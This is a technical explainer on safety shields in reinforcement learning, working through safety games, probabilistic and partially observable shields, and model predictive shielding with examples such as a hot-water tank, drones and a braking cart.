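# Safety shields for reinforcement learning: the prior knowledge they need, and how that limits them when many agents learn together

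## Reinforcement learning, safety rules and shields

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A safety shield is a component that blocks or replaces the agent's dangerous actions, both during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to outside inputs. Its shield enforces a formal rule about what must never happen and leaves everything else, including how to do the task well, to the learning algorithm.

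### Learning by trial and error

Most work on reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. After each move the agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

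The agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. It tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of future rewards, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the start, the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards.

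*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a drone that delivers a package across a grid in which some cells contain buildings. The states are the cells and the actions are the four compass directions. A southwest wind makes the outcomes uncertain. In one cell beside a building, the action "north" takes the drone to the intended cell with probability p, and the wind pushes it into the building with probability 1 − p.

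The drone can learn a good route with Q-learning, a classic algorithm in which the agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Estimates for untried actions do not change, so the agent has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know, as well as exploit the ones that already look best.

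Exploration can cause harm. The drone's table holds no information about the building until the drone has hit it, and one crash is usually not enough for the estimates to settle. In a simulator, crashing does no damage. On a physical machine, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, uncertainty about the dynamics makes every interaction exploratory in a sense, and any of them may cause a catastrophic failure. Training does not remove the problem. Könighofer and colleagues note that even an agent that only exploits, choosing the best action it knows, may choose an unsafe one.

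### Several agents at once

A Markov game extends the same model to several agents. At each time step every agent picks an action, and the combination of their choices, the joint action, determines the probabilities of the next state: P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). The agents may share one reward, as a team of warehouse robots would, or each may have its own, in which case their interests can conflict. (The "stochastic multiplayer games" of Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, are a close relative in which each state belongs to one player, so the players take turns instead of moving together.)

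From the inside, a Markov game looks different to each agent. Take two drones, and suppose the first treats the second as part of the scenery. The transition probabilities that the first drone experiences are then an average over what the second one does:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over all actions a₂,

where π₂ is the second drone's policy. If π₂ stays fixed, P₁ stays fixed too, and the first drone faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the second drone is also learning, π₂ changes, and P₁ changes with it. Early in training the second drone might enter a certain corridor 5% of the time; once it discovers that the corridor is a short cut, it might enter 60% of the time. For the first drone, the risk of the very same action in the very same cell has gone up twelvefold, though the wind and the buildings are as they were. An environment whose probabilities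 drift like this is non-stationary.

Single-agent work generally assumes that the transition function does not change over time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly, and Könighofer and colleagues include the behaviour of any other agents in the transition function, along with the weather.

### Three ways to seek safety

The least demanding approach puts safety into the reward by subtracting points whenever something bad happens. It needs no model of the environment, because the agent learns about danger from experience. Krasowski and colleagues consider this its main advantage and a good reason to use it where accidents do little harm. It gives no guarantee of safety during training, since the agent has to have an accident to receive the penalty. It gives only a weak guarantee afterwards, because an agent that maximises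 expected return will take a risk whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected penalty. If a short cut is worth 2 points and carries a 1% chance of a crash with a 100-point penalty, the expected loss is 1 point, and the optimal policy takes the short cut. A larger penalty fixes this case, but the designer has to find the right size for every case, and too large a penalty can teach the agent to do nothing. When Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent on slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava, it reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

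Another approach measures safety separately from reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the constrained Markov decision process as the common framework for safe reinforcement learning. In this framework, each action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the limit in effect caps the probability of failure. A widely used method turns the constraint back into a penalty, giving the reward r − λc, and adjusts the weight λ during learning, raising it when the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost is below d. The designer then sets the acceptable level of cost and doesn't have to guess λ.

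The constraint limits the average cost across runs. A policy that does no damage in 99 runs and ten units of damage in the hundredth exactly meets a limit of 0.1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a stricter version in which the total discounted cost must stay under the limit with probability 1. An even stricter version sets a limit that must hold at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that algorithms often rely on an external mechanism, such as a shield, to enforce this kind of limit.

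Vignola and colleagues point out that many algorithms for constrained processes satisfy the limit on expected cost only once learning has converged, and may exceed it before then. Their own algorithm keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode, with high probability, but it starts from a prior model of the dynamics with a known bound on its error.

Shielding blocks dangerous actions before they reach the environment, so its safety guarantee applies from the first training step and continues throughout use. If the shield's model covers every possible behaviour of the environment, the agent never violates the safety rule. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package in a grid shared with a second drone. The shield used a model in which the second drone actively tries to collide with the first. Over five runs, the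 shielded learner never broke the safety rule. An unshielded learner, penalised for violations, eventually reached a similar reward but took far longer.

There may be no route that is safe against every possible gust or malfunction. A shield can then use a probability threshold, allowing an action if the risk of a violation within a given number of steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, is no higher than the threshold. The total risk can still exceed the threshold, because the shield checks each action separately. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step process in which, at each step, action A is harmless and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that takes B all four times runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

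These guarantees hold only for the shield's model of the world. If the model omits a danger, the shield will not block the actions that lead to it.

### One time step with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The agent can open or close an inlet valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when open. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unspecified way, and the agent must learn to keep consumption low.

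Suppose the level is 95 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. If the valve opens now, it must stay open for three seconds. Up to 6 litres could flow in during that time with none flowing out, which would bring the level to 101. Opening the valve is therefore unsafe, even though the tank would not be full one second later. The shield forbids opening the valve at any level above 93.

A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses. It checks the level, determines which actions are safe, and passes the agent a list of them, which here contains only "close". The agent picks an action from the list, receives the new state and reward, and updates its policy as usual. In software the list is usually an action mask. If an agent's policy gives 60% probability to a forbidden action and 30% and 10% to two safe ones, the mask sets the first to zero and rescales the others to 75% and 25%.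 The learning rule must also account for the mask. In Q-learning, as Krasowski and colleagues explain, the maximum over next actions should include only the allowed ones. Some learning algorithms have no version that accepts a mask.

A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. If the water level is 95 litres and the agent proposes "open", the shield finds the action unsafe and sends "close" to the valve instead. At 50 litres, it would pass "open" through unchanged. This arrangement works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. But when the shield replaces "open" with "close", the environment returns a reward for closing the valve, and it is unclear whether that reward should be credited to the action the agent proposed or the one the shield sent.

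In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action that the shield chose, since otherwise the agent associates an action with consequences that action never had. Other researchers give the same advice.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends that the critic learn from the action the environment carried out. The critic is the component of many modern algorithms that estimates how good actions are.

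Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to learn from a rejected proposal. It can record a punishment for "open", and so learn that opening at 95 litres is bad without the tank ever overflowing. Or it can credit "open" with the reward that "close" earned. In that case the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions forever, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing them with safe ones. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the final policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

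The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms update a policy from actions that the policy chose, so Krasowski and colleagues expect them to do better with the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from any recorded action, so the executed one suits them. Some designs use both. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the proposed and executed actions, trains the critic on the executed one and penalises the policy for infeasible proposals.

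Whether the penalty helps is unclear. Krasowski and colleagues found that it improved training to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor. Alshiekh and colleagues found the reverse in a 15-by-9 grid world with a moving opponent. The only version that found the optimal path had no penalty and let the agent rank three actions, of which the shield executed the first safe one. The tasks and algorithms differ so much that neither result is strong evidence about the other.

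Both kinds of shield should also restrict the agent as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety. Alshiekh and colleagues call this condition minimal interference. Without it, a shield that kept the valve on one fixed safe schedule would be acceptable, even though the agent would learn nothing about energy. To show that their shields meet the condition, they prove that for every action a shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the shield's model and with everything observed so far, in which allowing the action would create a real chance of a violation, whatever the agent did next. A blocked action may still be safe in the actual environment. At 95 litres, the shield blocks opening the valve because its model allows for an outflow of zero, but somebody may well be running a bath, in which case opening it would be fine.

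A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. This holds provided that the agent can observe the shield's internal state where it matters and that how the shield replaces actions does not change over time.

### What a shield needs

The water tank's shield needs a safety specification, a formal rule that defines which sequences of states and actions are forbidden. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Two clauses keep the water level between empty and full, and two more enforce the three-second rule for the valve. A list of bad water levels could not express the valve rule, because it concerns the order of events.

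Building a shield also requires knowledge of how the environment can evolve. For the tank, the ranges of inflow and outflow are enough. This knowledge is expressed as an abstraction, a coarse model that includes every behaviour relevant to safety and can omit the rest, such as the heater's energy use. Pranger and Könighofer's software accepts either a model with probabilities or one in which an adversary makes the environment's choices. The user must usually also supply a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model.

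Finally, the shield needs an action to substitute for an unsafe one. For the tank, any action that the model classifies as safe will do. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice to the user, who might pick a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action to which the agent assigns the highest value. When computing the full set of safe actions would take too long, designers supply a recovery policy, a controller they already trust to keep the system safe or return it to safety. A preemptive shield can also need a fallback, because its list of safe actions may be empty. The software then offers the agent the least risky actions available.

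## The unsafe states a shield has to know

A car heading for a cliff is beyond saving some time before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues use this example to explain why a shield has to plan ahead. In an unsafe state, the car has gone over the edge, which violates the safety specification. In a losing state, the car is still on the road, but no choice of actions guarantees that it will stop in time. (Some papers call losing states "dangerous".)

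Suppose speed comes in whole cells per second and braking reduces it by one every second. A car at speed 4 that brakes at once covers another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops. If only five free cells are ahead, the car cannot stop in time, even though it is not yet in a forbidden state. A shield with only a list of forbidden states would let the car drive on and react at the last cell, where every action leads over the edge.

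Such a list is also the same whether the car's brakes are good or worn, because the cliff is in the same place. But a car with worn brakes has to slow down earlier, so more of its states are losing. The designer needs a model of how the car moves to find the losing states.

### The specification

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the losing states in advance. The hot-water tank from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand.

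The tank's safety specification describes which traces, meaning sequences of observations and actions, are acceptable. In linear temporal logic, where G means "at this and every later step" and X means "at the next step", it reads:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The clause beginning with "open ∧ X close" applies whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next. It requires the valve to stay closed for two more steps, three in all. The last clause likewise requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for three steps in all.

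In the technical sense used here, every violation of a safety specification happens within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a drone that has not arrived by then has violated it. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is not, because a late drone may still arrive. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can still help with such a goal by keeping the drone out of states from which it cannot reach the target, for example because its battery is too low.

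Standard algorithms turn the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action at each time step. If the trace breaks the rule, the automaton moves to an error state. The tank's automaton has to record whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds, or at least three, which gives six combinations. If each state of the environment also includes the automaton's state, a rule about the order of events becomes a rule about single states.

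### The abstraction and the game

A separate automaton, called the abstraction, describes the environment. For the tank, it tracks the water level. In one second, the level can stay the same, rise by up to 2 litres if the valve is open, or fall by up to 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction also has an error state, which it enters if the level changes in any other way. Alshiekh and colleagues require that the real process must never lead there, but they allow the abstraction to include behaviour that never occurs.

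The next step combines the two automata into a safety game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction. The two players, the environment and the system, take turns. The environment supplies an observation that the abstraction allows, and the system responds with an action. The system wins if the play never reaches the specification's error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers everything the abstraction permits, including the worst case.

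The tank's game has 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues count all the states in which the specification has failed as one state, and all the states in which the environment has left the abstraction as another. The total is consistent with six valve memories times 100 water levels, plus the two merged states.

An algorithm then works backwards from the failures. It starts with the set D₀ of unsafe states and enlarges it in rounds:

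Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ together with every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a move that leads into Dₖ.

The algorithm stops when a round adds no new states. D₀ and the states added to it are the losing states, and all other states form the winning region. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

The tank's safe levels are the whole numbers of litres from 1 to 99. If the valve has been open for one or two seconds, it must stay open for at least one more, and the level could rise by 2 litres. At 98 or 99 litres the tank could then overflow, so the first round marks these states as losing. It also marks 1 litre as losing if the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds. The second round adds 96 and 97 litres with the valve open for one second, because a rise of 2 litres would lead to a state that is already losing. It also adds 2 litres with the valve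 closed for one second. A third round adds no more states.

By this hand count, only nine combinations of level and valve history are losing. This agrees with Alshiekh and colleagues, who remark that all but a few states of the game are winning.

The shield allows an action if every outcome that the abstraction permits lies in the winning region. For the tank, this gives the following limits:

| How long the valve has kept its setting | Losing levels (litres) | "Open" allowed | "Close" allowed |
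|---|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 96 to 99 | up to 95 | never |
| Open for 2 seconds | 98 and 99 | up to 97 | never |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | none | up to 97 | from 4 |
| Closed for 1 second | 1 and 2 | never | from 3 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 1 | never | from 2 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | none | up to 93 | from 2 |

The last row contains the limit of 93 litres, because from 94, three seconds of inflow could bring the level to exactly 100, which the specification forbids. An open valve may close at 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow leave at least 1 litre. Below 4 it has to stay open, because the tank could run dry before the valve is free to open again. A valve that has already been closed for three seconds can open at any moment, which stops the level from falling, so it may stay closed at 3 or 2 litres and has to open only at 1.

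Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same winning region. Every winning state has at least one allowed action, so neither kind runs out of safe actions.

### What the abstraction can leave out

The calculation used neither the reward nor any probabilities. The limits in the table are the same whether an outflow of zero is common or happens once a year. For an absolute guarantee, the designer has to know which changes are possible, but not how likely they are. The abstraction can also be finite even when the real process has infinitely many states.

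Alshiekh and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. The car's neural network received its position and heading, while the shield's much cruder input showed which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, whereas an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to collect divers and surface before its oxygen runs out. The learning agent saw only the screen, while the shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board to enforce two rules about when to surface. The agent never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without a shield. These three quantities describe only a small part of the game, but the shield got them directly from the simulator's internal state.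 A shield on a physical machine would need sensors to measure such quantities reliably.

But the limits on what can happen matter a great deal. If the designer of the water tank knew only that the inflow lies between 1 and 3 litres a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 90 litres, and the agent would lose a little freedom. If the inflow could be as low as half a litre a second, no shield would be possible, because with an outflow of 1 litre a second the tank could eventually run dry from any level, even with the valve open.

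Worst-case models of the weather are similarly restrictive. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the wind probabilities in its drone example with an opponent that chooses the direction of each gust. Some cells two or three moves from a building then become losing, because the wind could blow the wrong way every time.

### When the environment leaves the abstraction

If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the system wins the play. Alshiekh and colleagues merge these cases into one state, which they call the "paradise state" because the system can no longer lose once it is there. Without such a convention, the environment could win from any state, for example by making 50 litres of water vanish in a second.

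The shield's guarantee ends when the abstraction fails, because the proof of correctness shows only that the specification cannot fail before then. The paradise state belongs to the winning region, and every action taken there leads back to it, so a shield built exactly as described would allow every action from then on.

Suppose somebody fits the tank with a new pump that delivers 3 litres a second. At 93 litres, the shield still lets the agent open the valve. After one second the level may have reached 96, which the abstraction rules out, and after three seconds the tank may have overflowed. The rise in the first second proves that the abstraction is wrong, and an engineer could use it to trigger an alarm, but the shield's construction includes no response to it. The abstraction can also fail when the equipment has no fault, because other agents in the same environment may learn to behave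 in ways that the designer did not include.

### Shields that accept some risk

Sensors and motors sometimes fail. A model that leaves out these failures underestimates the risk, but if the model allows them to fail at every step, there may be no winning region left. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed shields that keep an agent safe with high probability instead of with certainty. In tests on the arcade game *Pac-Man* and on service robots, learning took orders of magnitude fewer episodes with a shield than without.

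A probabilistic shield replaces the division into winning and losing states with a number. Let m(s, h) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. This is 1 if s is already unsafe. The risk of action a is then

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′.

The shield compares this figure with its threshold. The computation again works backwards. For any state s that is not already unsafe, m(s, h) is the risk of the safest action available there.

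The designer usually has to choose a finite horizon h. Without one, the shield would be almost as restrictive as an absolute shield, because a failure that has some small chance of occurring at every step will eventually occur. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery as the horizon. If the horizon is too short, the agent may reach a state in which every action is very risky, because the danger was more than h steps ahead when the shield last checked. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) points out this problem and sets the shield's threshold relative to the safest available action, so the shield always allows at least one action.

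This kind of shield needs more knowledge than the water tank's because the designer must supply the probability of each possible change as well as the list of changes. If the modeled chance of a gust is 5% but the true chance is 10%, a shield with a 5% threshold may allow actions with twice the intended risk. For cases where the model has to come from data, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to models that give a range for each probability.

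In return, the agent gains freedom. In one experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivered packages between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly around a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with a threshold of zero.

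The threshold applies to each action separately, which is why the four-step example in the previous section could reach a total risk of 34% under a 10% threshold. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a shield cannot enforce a limit on the total risk without also blocking some policies that respect it. This holds for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

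The proof uses a small example. Chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and each side offers one harmless action and one fatal action. The limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side respects the limit, but one that takes it on both sides is certain to end in disaster. Suppose the agent is on the left and proposes the fatal action. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which a shield cannot observe. Blocking the action interferes with a policy that takes it only on the left and so respects the limit, while allowing it on both sides lets the agent exceed the limit. With a limit of zero, this problem disappears because the fatal action is unacceptable whatever the agent would do on the other side.

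Heck and colleagues then looked for workable compromises. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the paths the agent did not take. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than an absolute shield would. An "optimistic" shield assumes the best about those paths. It allows every policy that respects the limit, but also some that exceed it.

Another of their designs starts by allowing only the safest actions and gradually permits more. When the agent proposes a new action after a particular history, the shield blocks it at first. After the episode, an algorithm calculates the worst total risk that would result from allowing it, and adds the permission if the risk stays within the limit. The shield adds permissions only between episodes, because adding them midway could push the total over the limit. These shields were safe and much less restrictive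 than the pessimistic ones, but they can need very large records of histories and actions. The calculation also requires a complete model with the correct probabilities.

le Court et al. (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also obtain a strict guarantee for both training and use, by adding information to the state. They too assume that the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics.

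### When the shield cannot see the whole state

The shields described so far can observe the exact state the agent is in. In many applications this is impossible, because sensors are noisy or something blocks the view. Researchers model these situations as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives an observation that may fit several states.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields that keep track of every state the agent could possibly be in. They call this set the belief support. After action a and observation z, the support B becomes

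B′ = all states s′ that can follow from some state in B under action a and that are compatible with z.

The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leaves the agent with a winning support, meaning that a single policy can keep the agent safe whichever state in the support it is in. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is harmless unless there is a gas leak. If the support includes one state with a leak, the shield has to stop the agent from switching on the light.

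The update uses no probabilities. An absolute guarantee has to cover every state in the support, however unlikely, so two situations with the same support are either both winning or both losing. The designer still has to specify every possible transition and which observations each state can produce. If the only aim is to avoid bad states, the model may include extra transitions that never occur, as with the water tank. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, Carr and colleagues require the exact set of possible transitions. A transition that exists only in the model could make the goal appear reachable when it is not.

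This approach is harder to compute because the number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states. The test environments were small grids, and most of the shields took seconds or minutes to compute. In one grid, an agent with a limited field of view had to escape from a faster robot. At one point the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent scanned the whole grid instead, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

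Across six such environments, an unshielded agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never broke it. Giving the agent the belief support without the shield did not keep it safe, because the support contains information about the present and the agent still had to discover by accident which actions were dangerous.

Two studies tested whether a trained agent learns enough from its shield to stay safe without it. Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 episodes. Violations over the whole of training averaged 1,867 when they switched it off suddenly and 27 when they phased it out gradually, with another 5 after training in the gradual case. Könighofer and colleagues used a two-player version of *Snake*. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was gone than agents that had never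 had one, even when they had received a penalty for each blocked action. Gradual removal may work well in some environments, but neither study found a way to keep the safety guarantee without the shield.

### Where the model comes from

Writing a model by hand takes time and expertise, and few people who work on reinforcement learning have training in formal modelling languages. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit automates this work for MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds. It adds slippery floors and other moving characters to the library, and can translate any environment in the extended library into a formal model.

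The user calls a single function to convert the definition of the grid into a file in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. A program called a model checker then computes the risk of every action in every state. Finally, a wrapper around the environment passes the list of allowed actions to the learning algorithm at each step. The user never has to read the PRISM file, but it is readable enough to check.

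In the test with slippery tiles beside lava, the agent had a 10% chance of sliding towards or away from the lava, depending on the tile. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept the agent some distance from the lava, and it slid into the lava only a few times during training. In another test, an opponent patrolled the grid along a fixed route. The model left out this route and represented the opponent as an adversary, so the shield's guarantee did not depend on how the opponent behaved. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while an unshielded agent was caught more and more often.

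The translation works because the simulator's code already contains everything the shield needs: where the lava is, how likely the agent is to slip, and what the other characters can do. The designer has all this information, although the learning agent starts without it. The model also matches the simulator by construction, so nobody has to write a function that maps observations to states of the model. A real warehouse has no source code to translate, so its designer would have to measure how often a robot's wheels slip, decide which features of the building matter for safety, and build the model from that.

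Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that faithful models are still very hard to build outside their grid worlds. Their software also stores each state of the model individually, which restricts it to small environments. They plan to add more compact representations and automatic translations for Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator, and PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments.

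## The recovery policy a shield falls back on

If a shield blocks "accelerate" on a moving car and sends nothing in its place, the car keeps moving at its current speed. A drone whose motors receive no command falls. A shield therefore needs a safe action to send instead, and how early it must step in depends on that action.

The safe action can come from the solved safety game, from a fixed default such as "stay", or from a separate recovery policy.

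### Stored actions and fixed defaults

The water tank's shield only has to look up an allowed action in the solved game, but the designer must solve the whole game in advance. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, points out that this work can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state. If each dimension can take 100 values, a cart with a pole balanced on it, which has four dimensions, has 100 million states. A robot with 11 dimensions has 10²². For a new building, the designer must solve the game again unless the state already includes the positions of the walls, which add more dimensions.

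When several actions are safe, the shield also has to choose between them. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) write in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that most shields either use a fixed fallback controller or sample actions at random until they find a safe one. Both methods ignore the task, so a robot may oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck and never reach its goal.

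Jin and colleagues' shield checks the learner's policy several steps ahead. If it finds a possible violation, it simulates the coming steps with its corrections applied, updates a temporary copy of the Q-table, and chooses the next action from that copy. In grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path. Jin and colleagues still assume that somebody has supplied a fallback controller with a proof of safety.

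A fixed default action needs almost no computation, but the designer has to be sure that it is safe wherever the shield might use it and stays safe for as long as the shield repeats it. Stopping is the obvious candidate, and how well it works depends on the machine.

A small robot rolling along a corridor at half a metre a second can stop within a few centimetres, so stopping is safe almost everywhere if nothing else in the corridor moves. If a second robot comes the other way and doesn't brake, it will hit the first one even if the first has stopped.

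A car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway and braking at 6 m/s² needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. If a lorry is standing 50 metres ahead, the car cannot brake in time. If the road ahead is empty, the car stops without hitting anything, but it is then stationary in a lane where the traffic behind is moving at 100 km/h. Steering onto the hard shoulder first would be better, but the shield then needs information about where the shoulder is and whether the lane in between is clear.

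An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because it needs airspeed to stay up. The closest equivalent is to circle at a safe height, which works until the fuel runs low.

### Model predictive shielding

A fallback policy must bring the machine to a safe condition without an accident and then keep it there. Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, uses simulation at every time step to check whether the machine can reach that condition. Only the policy's ability to keep it there needs a proof in advance.

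The recovery policy has two parts. One steers the machine towards a resting condition, and the other holds it there. Bastani's examples are a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering and a swimming robot treading water. The invariant set is the set of states from which the holding part keeps the machine safe forever. It is called invariant because the machine never leaves it while the holding part is in control.

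At each time step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the learner's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the recovery policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated path reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the shield lets the learner's action through. Otherwise it runs the recovery policy for one step.

A state is recoverable if this simulation of the recovery policy succeeds from it. The proof of safety is by induction. The machine starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. Suppose its present state is recoverable. If the learner's action passes the check, the next state is recoverable too. If the action fails, the recovery policy takes the next step along a path that leads safely to the invariant set, so the next state is again recoverable.

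Suppose a cart is 30 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres a second. The recovery policy brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the shield runs its check once a second. A cart moving at speed v with deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop.

The learner proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After one second the cart would have covered 11 metres and would be moving at 12 metres per second, 19 metres from the wall. Braking from there takes 144/8 = 18 metres, so the shield allows the action because the cart could still stop 1 metre from the wall.

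A second later the learner proposes the same action again. This would leave the cart 6 metres from the wall at 14 metres a second, when it would need 24.5 metres to stop. The shield blocks the action and brakes instead, which slows the cart to 8 metres a second with 9 metres left. At that speed it needs 8 metres to stop. The learner can take over again as soon as it proposes an action that passes the check, even if the cart is still moving.

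The simulation has to be long enough to include the whole stop. Braking from 12 metres a second takes three seconds. In a two-second simulation, the cart would still be moving at 4 metres a second at the end, so the shield would reject the first proposal even though it was safe. A horizon that is too short makes the shield stricter than necessary but never makes it unsafe.

Nobody has to prove that the steering part of the recovery policy works either, because the shield simulates the outcome every time. Bastani even trains this part with reinforcement learning. If this part steers badly, more simulations fail and the shield blocks more of the learner's actions.

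Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole, where the learner had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole tilt by more than 0.15 radians. Training runs lasted 200 steps, and in test runs of that length the learner was safe even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded learner's probability of being in a safe state fell almost to zero, while the shielded version stayed safe. Bastani also tried a shield with the holding part alone. It was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the invariant set.

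The method needs an exact, deterministic model of how the machine moves and sensors that locate obstacles accurately. The designer doesn't have to know the obstacles in advance, because each simulation uses their current positions.

### The cost of a weak recovery policy

Every recoverable state belongs to the winning region, since the recovery policy is a strategy that keeps the system safe from that state. But many winning states may not be recoverable. If the cart's recovery policy brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, stopping from 12 metres per second takes 36 metres, and the shield rejects even the learner's first proposal. The shield is stricter only because its recovery policy doesn't use the cart's brakes fully. Likewise, a cart's ability to swerve around an obstacle doesn't make any more states recoverable if its recovery policy only brakes in a straight line.

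A shield like this does not meet Alshiekh and colleagues' condition of minimal interference, because it blocks actions after which the system could still stay safe.

A recovery policy can also be safe but unhelpful. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this as recovery regret. In each state s where the recovery policy π takes over, they compare the best return still available with the best return available after π's action:

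V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s))

The recovery regret is the average of this difference over the states the agent visits, counting zero wherever the learner stays in control. If the recovery policy stops a robot in front of an obstacle it could have driven around, the regret is high. The learner also gets little chance to discover the way around, because the shield halts it at the same place every time.

Banerjee and colleagues' remedy is a planner that searches a few steps ahead for the recovery actions with the highest reward, using the learner's value estimates for everything beyond that horizon. Every state on the planned route must be recoverable under the original recovery policy, which also takes over if the planner finds no route. The planner therefore makes better use of the recoverable states but doesn't add to them. They prove that, as the planner's search becomes exhaustive, the regret falls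 to the order of γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

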